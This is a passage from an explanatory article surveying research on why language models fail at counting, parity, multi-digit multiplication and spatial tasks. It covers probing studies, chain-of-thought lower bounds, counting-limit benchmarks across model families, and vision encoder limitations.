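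Dai and Fan found that a typical model loses count of identical symbols at around 50. This is probably because training does not find the settings that would make the model count correctly. The limits above are far too loose to explain a failure at 50, and crowded vectors can't be the cause because a row of identical symbols uses only one vector.

### What a network can represent and what it learns

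Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, on sequences of up to 200 tokens and vocabularies of up to 512. Errors rose steadily with vocabulary size until the models did no better than always guessing the average count, n/m. Models with more dimensions handled larger vocabularies before falling to that level, as the theory predicts, and so did models with more layers and heads. The researchers call this a sharp transition at d = m, but they describe a gradual decline in their results.

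Sequence length was a separate problem. Models trained on 50-token sequences with 32 different tokens made far larger errors as soon as the test sequences were longer, even with the same vocabulary. They still needed the same number of perpendicular directions, so they had evidently learned a procedure that worked only at the lengths they were trained on.

The same researchers also tested four small language models released in 2024, requiring them to answer immediately with a number. Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B got much worse as lists grew from five items to 30. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did much better. A shortage of directions is an unlikely cause, because the lists contained at most eight different items and these models have thousands of dimensions. Because the models are similar in size, the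 difference in their results also suggests that training matters, although the researchers used only ten lists for each combination of length and vocabulary.

Yes-or-no questions give researchers a more precise way to study this gap between what a network can represent and what it learns. *Parity* is the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, and *majority* is the question of whether it contains more 1s than 0s. Changing a single symbol always changes the parity, but it changes the majority only when the string is almost evenly balanced. Parity therefore requires an exact count, while a rough one is usually enough for majority.

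Transformers can represent parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s), but they fail to learn it on long strings. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the random settings from which training starts. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random settings almost certainly has many strings on which changing any one symbol barely changes its output. Parity has no such strings, because changing any symbol flips the answer, so the settings that compute it occupy zero volume in the space of all possible settings. In their experiments, transformers reliably learned majority (whether more than half the symbols are 1s), which has a great many of these strings.

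Kövér and colleagues call parity "provably unlearnable" on this basis, but that claim goes further than the theorem. The theorem covers the random initialization where training begins, and the evidence that training stays close to such functions is experimental. The theorem also applies to reporting the first symbol of a very long string, which is an easy task. It does explain why a random initialization is a bad starting point for learning to count exactly.

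*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), a Chicago study, shows the same gap within a single network. The researchers trained a model with only two layers and four heads per layer to multiply four-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer can depend on several smaller products and a carry. In 12 × 34, the units digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products and everything carried from the columns before it.

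With standard training, the model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. It got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers, and a 12-layer model got stuck in the same way. The researchers then trained the two-layer model to also predict each column's sum, including the carry, as it produced the corresponding digit, and its accuracy rose to 99%. Two layers were therefore enough to represent the multiplication, but standard training had settled on a partial solution that no small adjustment could improve. Size may still help, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a two-billion-parameter model reached 95%.

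Some researchers blame transformers' errors in multiplication on the need to combine information from distant digits. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a single line. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, where long multiplication only requires combining neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for combining them from numbers of two to six binary digits, and then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 digits without an error in the tests. But the grid already contains all the pairwise products, and the network applies its rule repeatedly, roughly once for each digit. A small transformer also learned the single step perfectly from the same grid, but failed when it had to repeat the step many times. The layout evidently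 helps, as does a rule that the network can repeat reliably.

### Keeping a written tally

A model can avoid the problems of both methods by writing a running count in its chain of thought, as in the "strawberry" example. It then doesn't need to average over the whole sequence or invert 1/c, and it counts the thousandth token the same way as the first. But the number of steps grows with the length of the list.

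Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that no shorter method would work. Their paper, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, analyses a simplified transformer in which each head looks at exactly one position. If the number of written steps grew more slowly than the length of the input, fixing some of the input symbols could settle the answer, whatever the others were. That can't happen with parity, which depends on every symbol, so the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the input. When the researchers trained real transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols, the models could skip some of the running parities but needed to write about one in three.

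Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues prove a similar result for majority in *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2026). In their simplified model, only a fixed amount of information can pass from any earlier stretch of text to the step that produces the next token. Their method keeps a tally in binary and takes about n log n tokens, because the totals get longer.

The two simplified models differ on parity. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, parity needs no written steps, because a single bit, even or odd, summarises everything so far. Majority is hard in that model, but Kövér and colleagues found that real transformers learn it easily, probably because ordinary attention can average over the whole string. So neither proof applies directly to real models. Still, GPT-5.2 behaved much as Tomlinson and colleagues predicted. On majority problems with up to 101 symbols, its accuracy fell towards chance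 with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens it used rose roughly in line with the length of the string.

A more general theory, surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), compares transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. Without written steps, a transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Exact counting is in this class. A majority gate can test whether the number of 1s exceeds any chosen threshold if the input is padded with extra 0s or 1s, and a row of such gates gives the exact count. This limit therefore does not rule out counting in a single pass. However, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*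 (2024) shows that if the precision stays fixed, the transformer can do only what fixed-depth circuits without majority gates can do, and those circuits cannot count exactly on inputs of every length.

A transformer can compute more if it writes out enough steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays within TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can keep a tally, or carry out any other procedure that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, completes in a number of steps proportional to that length. In November, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that more steps keep helping, however many are already allowed. For an input of length n, for example, transformers can solve some problems with about n¹·⁰¹ steps that they can't solve with any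 fixed multiple of n.

These theorems show that suitable settings exist. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which proved the link with Turing machines, warns that this does not mean transformers can learn to use the steps effectively. Gemma 2 had not learned to do so reliably. When Yehudai and colleagues let it reason step by step about a list containing six 2s, it went through the items one at a time, inserted a 2 that was not in the list, and answered seven.

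## Experiments on how models count and where they fail

The usual explanation for letter-counting errors is tokenization, since a model receives "berry" as one unit rather than as separate letters. If that were the whole explanation, the network would hold no record of how its tokens are spelled. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested this on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with two to nine billion parameters. Each model had to complete sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is" with a number, without writing any steps first. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and most of the models did little better than guessing.

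The researchers then used *probes* to look for the count inside the networks. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one fact from the numbers inside a network, in this case how often a letter occurs. They tested each probe on words it had not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes that read a single token gave the right count for that token over 90% of the time in the early layers. Probes at the last token of a word, where the model has to combine the word's pieces, were right over 80% of the time. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy fell below 80%.

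When Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, its final layer had lowered the probability of the correct answer. The layer's attention step had removed about 9% of the probability on average, and its *feed-forward network*, the small network that follows attention, had removed another 8%.

These models therefore encode a good deal of information about spelling, and hidden letters can't fully explain their errors. The paper's conclusion that the models work out the right count and then suppress it is less certain, because a probe can do some of the counting itself. If a network records separately that "strawberry" has an r in third place and another in eighth, a linear probe can add these records even if the network never does.

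Splitting items into more tokens doesn't necessarily make them harder to count. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count the items in bracketed lists of 3 to 15. Some lists contained common words, and others contained random strings of letters and digits, which took about four times as many tokens per item. All seven did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, perhaps because the strings are easier to tell apart.

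Qwen 2.5 32B also did much better on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. It correctly counted all 20 lists of ten common words but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Neither tokenization nor attention spread over too many items would make eleven words so much harder to count than twelve.

### Counting identical symbols

In May 2026 Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, introduced a test without any spelling or meaning. The model sees a row such as "a, a, a, a" and has to reply with a single integer and no explanation. It has no tools. The test measures what they call *Stable Counting Capacity*, as follows:

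1. Start with a length L of 32 and pick 16 random lengths within 20% of it, from 26 to 38.
2. Ask the model to count a row of each length, and average the sizes of its errors.
3. If the average error is below 5% of L, move on to longer rows.
4. If it isn't, try lengths between the longest that passed and the shortest that failed until the limit is clear.

Because the lengths are random, a model cannot pass by repeating one number. However, a model that is off by four on every row of about 100 symbols still passes, so the score does not strictly measure how high a model can count exactly.

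All 126 model variants that Dai and Fan tested had a counting limit far below the length of text they could accept. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, followed the true count closely and then jumped to numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Across all models, 500 was the most common wrong answer after the count failed. About 5% of replies contained no valid number.

Dai and Fan later revised the paper and made the test stricter. They now ask about every length in turn, starting from one, and accept only exact answers. A model's limit is the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. This is the version that gave a median limit of 50 across 205 models. Some of its results for successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI are surprising:

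| Model | Limit with reasoning off | Limit with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, so the smaller differences mean little, but the drop from 618 to 158 is much too large to be noise. Newer models in these two families were better at mathematics and often worse at counting a's. Claude Fable 5, which Levent Alpöge used to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, had a limit of 317. The median over the whole catalogue still rose, from 44 for models released in 2025 to 56 for 2026 models. The catalogue stops before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

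The limit also depends on how the row is formatted. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 a's when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). A general counting procedure would work equally well with any separator. Still, when Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 formats, the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

Some wrong answers follow a pattern. Gemini 3.7 Flash could count to about 350, and 32 of its 47 errors beyond that limit were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words, it gave "one hundred ninety-seven" for a row of 297. When they asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 trials, on rows of up to 479 symbols. It had evidently kept the units and tens but lost one of the hundreds. Since the error persisted when the answer format changed, it must have occurred before the model wrote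 its answer, possibly in its written reasoning.

### Counting while doing something else

In the first version of their paper, Dai and Fan reported that a second task disrupts counting. GPT-5.4 mini had to count symbols and answer a question in the same reply. Its counting errors were larger when the question required reasoning or reading code than when the extra text was irrelevant code of the same length. Keeping a second count interfered less. They concluded that counting and problem-solving compete for the same limited resource.

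Their later experiments weakened this conclusion. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash several kinds of extra work and repeated each test five times. Claude's limit fell to 67% of its normal value while it followed a chain of pointers, in which each entry names the next one to look up. Gemini's fell to 81% while it applied a rule to a grid. But a grid of the same length with the answer printed also lowered Gemini's limit, to 91%, and five repetitions were too few to tell the two effects apart. Another task, applying a rule to a single row, had lowered the limits to 64% and 72% of normal when each test was run only once. After five repetitions, it had no more effect than the control tasks.

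### Does losing count mean that models cannot follow rules?

Dai and Fan originally drew the sweeping conclusion from these limits that models only imitate rule-following. They argued that anyone who has grasped a rule as simple as "add one for each item" can keep applying it, but every model eventually stops. In their view, models count with a finite supply of internal states, much as a person counts on fingers.

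The test is too narrow to show that a model cannot add one. It requires a single integer with no explanation, so a model with reasoning switched off has to answer without writing anything down. A person looking at 300 identical letters without pointing at them or marking them would probably lose count too, even though they know how to add one.

Dai and Fan's best reply is that reasoning models can write notes before they answer, yet their counting limits are hardly any higher. But identical symbols make such notes unusually hard to use. A model that has written "20" must next find the 21st "a", which looks like all the others. A person would keep their place with a finger. In a list of different words, the model can write "20. window" and look for the word after "window".

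Models follow rules much better when they can write down their progress. The revised paper reports that three models followed pointer chains and did similar step-by-step tasks at lengths up to several times their counting limits. In another test, models tracked four objects through a series of swaps. Reasoning raised the limit in 12 of 13 models, typically by a factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting. The models could not have gained so much from writing out the swaps if they had no general ability to follow rules.

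The revised paper drops the original claim and proposes, as a hypothesis, that counting measures how well a model keeps a running summary that no single part of the text records. One supporting finding is that models with higher counting limits also tend to complete longer tasks in tests by the evaluation group METR, even among models of similar general ability. But Dai and Fan found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it rests on 24 models. They could not show that knowing a model's counting limit improves predictions of its METR result.

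### Is the count lost or only unreadable?

For the first version, Dai and Fan also examined the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model made its first error at 27 symbols and soon began repeating the same answers, first 60 and later 100. At four layers, they found a direction in which the internal state moved steadily as the count rose. This pattern disappeared at the length where the answers went wrong.

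The researchers also replaced parts of the network's internal state with the corresponding parts from rows of other lengths. Around layer 31 of 62, they could change the answer by replacing the states at the symbols. Around layer 51, replacing only the state at the end of the prompt was enough. The model apparently builds up the count along the row and, in later layers, moves it to the position from which it answers.

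By contrast, Bai and Mehrotra tested two models of about 30 billion parameters in *Count Me If You Can* (ICML 2026). They could still recover the correct count from a model's internal state when it answered wrongly. Ait Hou and colleagues found the same in their seven models. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer still read the correct count 85 to 96% of the time.

Some of this conflict probably comes from how the researchers trained their probes. Dai and Fan trained theirs only on rows that the model had counted correctly, then applied them to longer rows. Ait Hou and colleagues trained theirs on every length from 3 to 15, including lengths that the models usually got wrong. In a test closer to Dai and Fan's method, they trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. That probe was never right and read every longer list as about ten. But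 a probe trained on every length except one could usually read the missing length, at least for lengths from 11 to 14, so the models had encoded the count even though a probe trained on short lists couldn't detect it.

Dai and Fan's later work on six open models supports a position between the two. Beyond each model's limit, the probe's reading from the earliest layer they checked still rose with the true count in all six, but more slowly than below it, and in one model barely at all. In the last layer, the reading fell as the count rose. None of these probes gave the exact count, but they too were trained only on shorter rows, so a better-trained probe might have.

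Probes can also mislead when the prompt is a row of identical symbols. A longer row always means a higher count, so a probe that seems to read the count may only be reading the prompt's length. Dai and Fan checked this by mixing the target symbol with others. They could read the count and the length separately, which shows that the models represent the count itself. Even so, the models' immediate answers on these mixed rows were exact only 10 to 48% of the time.

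If the count survives inside the model, something late in the network must be causing the wrong answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traced the error to particular feed-forward networks in three small models. When asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B always answered 14. In each model, a feed-forward network about nine-tenths of the way through replaced a better number with the wrong one. Putting commas between the words corrected the 3B model's answer but not the 1B model's.

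Turning such components down helps only sometimes, and there is no single faulty part that developers could remove from every model. Bai and Mehrotra improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% this way, without harming low counts. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late feed-forward network, which corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models. The same change corrected only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it fixed 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

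### A counter that works

If networks arranged counts along a curve, probes trained on short lists would fail on longer ones, because a straight line fitted to the start of a curve soon diverges from it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such a curve while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that counts successfully, decides where to break a line of text.

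Many documents limit each line to a fixed number of characters. To continue such a document correctly, a model has to know how many characters the current line contains, how long the lines usually are and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks reliably at every width.

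The model counts the characters in a line by adding up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. It represents this running total as a position on a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable. A straight line would put 150 counts too close together, and giving each count its own direction would require 150 dimensions. Attention then compares the total with the usual line width to estimate how much room is left, and the model checks this against the length of the word it plans to write.

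The researchers confirmed that the model uses this count by changing it. In one example, with a line 42 characters long, they replaced the model's internal count with the average for another length, and its decision about whether to start a new line changed accordingly.

This counter shows that a transformer can learn to count, and that it can represent the length of a token whose letters it never sees. But it works under favourable conditions. Text with fixed line widths is common in training data, and every line break serves as practice. The count resets at each new line, so it never had to exceed 150 in these experiments. It is also approximate. Probes in an early layer were off by about five characters on average, which often makes no difference to where a line should break but would make the answer to "how many a's?" wrong. The features that represent higher counts also each cover a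 wider range. Bai and Mehrotra similarly found that neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than neighbouring low ones.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break test on open models and found that size alone did not determine how well a model did.

### Whether models count one item at a time

People count exactly by pairing each item with the next number. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, studied whether models do this without being told to. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B and three sizes of Llama. One task was to say how many letters or words a row contained, and the other was to write a letter or word a given number of times, from 10 to 100.

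The instructions came in four versions. One told the model to count explicitly, using numbers or marks to keep track. Another said nothing about how to count, a third allowed it to count only "in your mind", and the last forbade counting.

Without instructions on how to count, none of the models systematically went through the items one by one. GPT-5 might have done some counting unseen, since OpenAI does not reveal its full reasoning, but its accuracy also fell without the instruction to count. The GPT and Gemini models usually made small errors, which suggests that they were estimating. Explicit counting helped throughout, but it helped much more with writing a row than with counting an existing one. This fits the difficulty of keeping one's place among identical items, since a finished row of A's has no labels, while a model that writes "1 A, 2 A, 3 A" adds them as it goes.

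Models can count short lists of different words almost perfectly if they are told to list the items before giving the total. When Ait Hou and colleagues gave this instruction to three of the models they tested, Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B, each was right at least 97% of the time on lists of 10 to 15 words. The odd-number errors almost disappeared. These models already had a method that worked but didn't use it when asked for the number alone.

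A weaker model can make mistakes even when it writes out its steps, as Gemma 2 2B did with its list of 2s. In another trial by Yehudai and colleagues, the same model wrote code for a counting loop, but the code was never run, and the model guessed ten instead of eleven.

### Counting with a program

Running the code makes a large difference, and for enumerative counting as well as item counting. A problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest with whole-number answers, concerns triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶ = 729. The task is to find how many of them make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187. There are about 387 million triples, but a short Python program can avoid checking each one:

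```
from collections import Counter
m = 3**7
cubes = Counter(a**3 % m for a in range(1, 3**6 + 1))
print(sum(cubes[x] * cubes[y] * cubes[-(x + y) % m]
          for x in cubes for y in cubes))
```

The third line records how many of the 729 numbers have a cube with each possible remainder. For every pair of remainders x and y, the program then looks up how many numbers have a cube whose remainder brings the total to a multiple of 2,187. It checks only about 257,000 pairs, and the answer is 885,735.

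Finding this by hand takes some number theory. A cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. Three cubes therefore add up to a multiple of 9 only if all three numbers are multiples of 3, or if one is and the cubes of the other two leave remainders of 1 and 8.

If exactly one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3, that multiple can be in any of three positions and have any of 243 values. One of the other numbers can be any of the 486 that are not multiples of 3, and exactly one value then works for the last number. This gives 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples. If all three numbers are multiples of 3, dividing each by 3 leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, which gives another 531,441 triples.

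No single step is very hard, but one slip ruins the answer. In 2025 Epoch AI had Grok 4 try the problem 100 times without a program, and it was right twice. At the time, this was one of only four problems, out of 105 from three school contests, that no model had solved in the standard tests. Epoch AI attributed the failures to the length of the calculation and expected later models to be more reliable. By the summer of 2026, NVIDIA's system had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad without any tools, so Grok 4's result is weak evidence about the models of late that year.

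Epoch AI also objected that xAI had published contest scores Grok 4 achieved with Python switched on. Contestants are meant to solve the problems by hand, and a program can remove the difficulty. Here, a program can check every triple because their number is finite and fairly small. Checking cases one by one could not settle the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which covers graphs of every size.

Even a program that counts a row of a's can return the wrong number if the model has to retype the row and makes a mistake. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical symbols into a tool without counting them. Both copied perfectly up to a few hundred symbols, then began to make the same kinds of mistakes as in counting. A program that reads the original file avoids this problem.

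## Spatial problems, from geometry in coordinates to reading images

Models can solve many geometry problems without picturing anything, because coordinates turn positions into numbers and shapes into equations. One problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination is to find the point in the fourth quadrant where the parabola y = x² − 4 crosses a copy of itself rotated 60° counterclockwise about the origin.

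### Geometry in coordinates

According to Epoch AI, the leading models of mid-2025 all solved this problem reliably, and in the same way. A point (x, y) is on the rotated curve if turning it back by 60° puts it on the original. Turning it back gives the point

(x/2 + √3y/2, −√3x/2 + y/2)

Putting these coordinates into the equation of the original parabola and multiplying out gives

x² + 2√3xy + 3y² + 2√3x − 2y − 16 = 0

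A crossing point is also on the original curve, so y can be replaced with x² − 4:

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

This equation has four solutions, each giving a crossing in a different quadrant. In the fourth quadrant, x is (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31, and y is (3 − √57)/2, or about −2.27.

A person who sketches the curve may notice that the parabola is its own mirror image in the vertical axis. Rotating a shape by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in one line and then in another at 30° to the first. If the first line is the vertical axis, the first reflection leaves the parabola unchanged, so the second has the same effect as the whole rotation. The second line is y = −√3x. Points on a mirror line do not move, so the parabola meets its image wherever it crosses this line:

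x² − 4 = −√3x

This is a quadratic equation, which most school pupils can solve, and it gives the same answer. It is also one of the two factors of the models' longer equation. The sketch saves some work only because the parabola's axis of symmetry passes through the centre of rotation. The models' method would still work for a curve such as y = x² + x − 4, where the shortcut fails.

Areas can be calculated from coordinates too. Another problem from the same contest asks for the area of an irregular region that turns out to equal the area of a simple triangle. None of the models used this fact. They worked out the coordinates of the region's corners and applied the *shoelace formula*, which gives the area of any polygon whose sides don't cross:

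area = ½ |(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) + (x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + … |

For a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 3), the only nonzero term in the shoelace formula is 4 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 12, and the area is half of that, 6. Calculations like this suit a language model because it can write down each step and use it in the next.

Building a solid can reveal features that someone working with coordinates would have to think to check. Epoch AI asked several AI models about a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. Two faces are equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, and the other two are right-angled triangles whose shorter sides have length 1. The models had to say what solid two of these tetrahedra make when glued together along a right-angled face. The correct answer is a pyramid with a square base, which has five faces. The obvious answer is a solid with six, because the tetrahedra have eight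 faces between them and the gluing hides two. Anyone who builds the solid from cardboard can see that the two remaining right-angled triangles lie in the same plane and form the square.

Coordinates give the same result. The corners of the first tetrahedron can be

A = (0, 0, 0), B = (1, 0, 0), C = (1, 1, 0), P = (½, ½, 1/√2)

Every edge has length 1 except AC, which has length √2, so the right-angled faces are ABC and APC. If APC is the glued face, the second tetrahedron is the mirror image of the first in the plane through A, P and C. Reflecting a point in this plane swaps its first two coordinates, so B goes to (0, 1, 0). The third coordinate, the height, is zero for A, B, C and this new corner, and the four points form a square.

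Epoch AI gave each model ten attempts in 2025. Grok 4 was right six times, Gemini 2.5 Pro three times, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never. Grok 4 always used coordinates, yet its four wrong answers all described the six-faced solid. The calculation is too short for its length to explain the errors. A solver also has to think of checking whether any faces line up, and nothing in the problem suggests that they might.

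Other problems do lead to very long calculations. One is to find the probability that a line through two random points in a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. Grok 4 solved it with an integral over four variables, two coordinates for each point. The official solution instead starts with a similar problem for triangles, uses the result for rectangles, and then uses both results for the hexagon. In another problem, someone cuts a cardboard triangle into six pieces, turns three of them over and rearranges all six into a new triangle with a hexagonal hole. The hole's sides are given, and the task is to find the length of the cuts. A person can label five lengths on the diagram and write five equations. Working out the coordinates of every corner after the pieces have moved takes far longer. This cardboard problem was another of the four contest problems that no model had solved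 in the standard tests by mid-2025.

Epoch AI concluded that spatial intuition seemed to be uniquely human. Lacking it matters little when a model gets the right answer by sound algebra, since a proof with coordinates is as valid as one with a diagram and often easier to check. It matters more when the solver has to notice something that nobody mentioned, as with the glued tetrahedra, or when the algebra becomes too long. A reader may also learn less from the algebra. The official hexagon solution shows that the answer to the triangle question is the same for every triangle, which a reader would be unlikely to notice in a four-variable integral.

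A newer result suggests that symbols can replace pictures well beyond school geometry. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and goal themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. However, its score depended heavily on the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

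### Layouts described in text

Descriptions of rooms usually give relative positions, such as a lamp to the left of the sofa and a door behind it, rather than coordinates. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested 13 models on written descriptions of 100 simulated homes in eight languages. Their questions have six levels of difficulty. The lowest three are about facts in the description, such as where an object is or how several objects are arranged. The fourth requires a change of viewpoint. For example, if a lamp is on your left when you face north, it is to the west, and it will be behind you when you turn to face east. Questions at the fifth level are about how the scene changes after someone moves things, and those at the sixth require a map of the scene as structured data.

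The models did much worse when they had to change viewpoint. Whenever a model answered more than 40% of the simplest questions correctly, it scored less than half as high on the viewpoint questions. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the simplest questions right, but on the viewpoint questions it scored 10% when it answered immediately and 43% when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same questions by 16 percentage points.

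Pan and colleagues then gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, without letting them take notes or draw. The speakers got none of the viewpoint questions right in any language. On the questions about moved objects they averaged 41%, close to GPT-4o's 40% on the full set. Pan and colleagues blame the written format, which they say puts too much strain on working memory.

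That is plausible for people, who would normally sketch a plan of the room. But skipped questions counted as wrong, and all the questions people skipped were about viewpoints or several successive changes, so the zeros may partly reflect giving up. The explanation is harder to apply to models, because a transformer can attend to every word of the description throughout. People and models may therefore fail the same questions for different reasons. Still, the comparison shows that a low score on such a test does not mean a model lacks a skill that people have. The experiment is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because most of the 13 it tested were small or already old.

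Large grids make spatial questions depend on counting. *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the quarter of a square grid of dots that contained a single X. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without written reasoning, was right 98% of the time on the smallest grids but 61% on the largest, which had up to 300 rows. GPT-4o fell from 80% to 22%. Most of the errors came from misreading the X's position, and the models usually named the right quarter for the position they had settled on.

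Removing the spaces between dots in the original grids greatly improved accuracy. OpenAI's tokenizer had turned each dot and its space into one token, but without the spaces it could combine up to 32 dots into a single token. Claude had solved a small grid puzzle when every cell had its own token, but when each dot in a row of 300 has its own token, a model again has to count many identical symbols, which is difficult.

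### How a picture becomes tokens

Models usually receive a picture as square patches. A picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, divided into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. Each patch contains 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. A network called the *visual encoder* turns these numbers into an embedding for each patch, using attention to include information from other patches. Many systems then merge neighbouring patches to save computation. Merging four at a time leaves 1,024 image tokens for the language model.

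The encoder learns to keep the information that was useful in training. If it was trained to match pictures with captions, recording that a picture shows a maze would have helped much more than recording where each path leads. A line that crosses 20 patches is also split among 20 embeddings, and the network has to identify them as parts of the same line.

Even a perfect encoder would have to infer depth, because a photograph is flat. An object's width in a photograph is proportional to its real width divided by its distance from the camera, so a 20-centimetre-wide box one metre away looks as wide as a 40-centimetre-wide box two metres away. People judge depth from clues such as shadows, overlaps and the usual sizes of things, and a model has to learn to use the same clues.

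Liu (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, traced one failure to the encoder, which represented an assembly diagram and a video of the same step so differently that they could not be matched. The encoder did represent drawings well enough to compare them with other drawings, and videos well enough to compare them with other videos.

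### Counting blocks and following lines

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions that require very little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle, finding a missing piece and choosing how a solid looks from another side. When the benchmark came out in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. On a 20-question version, Gemini did better than three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind six-year-olds, although all the children came from one school.

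Counting blocks in a drawing of a stack was among the hardest tasks. Gemini got 20.5% of these questions right, while the adults got them all right. For example, a stack might stand on a square of four cells, with three blocks on the back cell, two on each side cell and one on the front cell. Only six of the eight blocks are visible from above the front corner, but the other two must be there to hold up the top one. A person can read the height of each column and add 3 + 2 + 2 + 1. The addition is easy, so a model that fails has probably misread the heights or left out the hidden blocks.

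Chen and colleagues suggest that models fail because they compress shapes into something like words, which cannot capture exact details. In one puzzle, three tangled lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini described a line's route in words, noting where it went left or curved down, but switched to a different line at a crossing and ended at the wrong bin. A person would follow the line by eye without needing to describe it.

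This explanation fits the example, but two results count against it. Chen and colleagues also tested models that answer by drawing on the picture, so they did not have to put the route into words. The best of these scored only 18.3% on an adapted set of questions, and none solved any of the mazes. Gemini scored 83% on one of the line-following tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero. Gemini could not have done so well if the conversion into tokens always destroyed the necessary information. The encoder's quality and the training probably matter more than the use of tokens.

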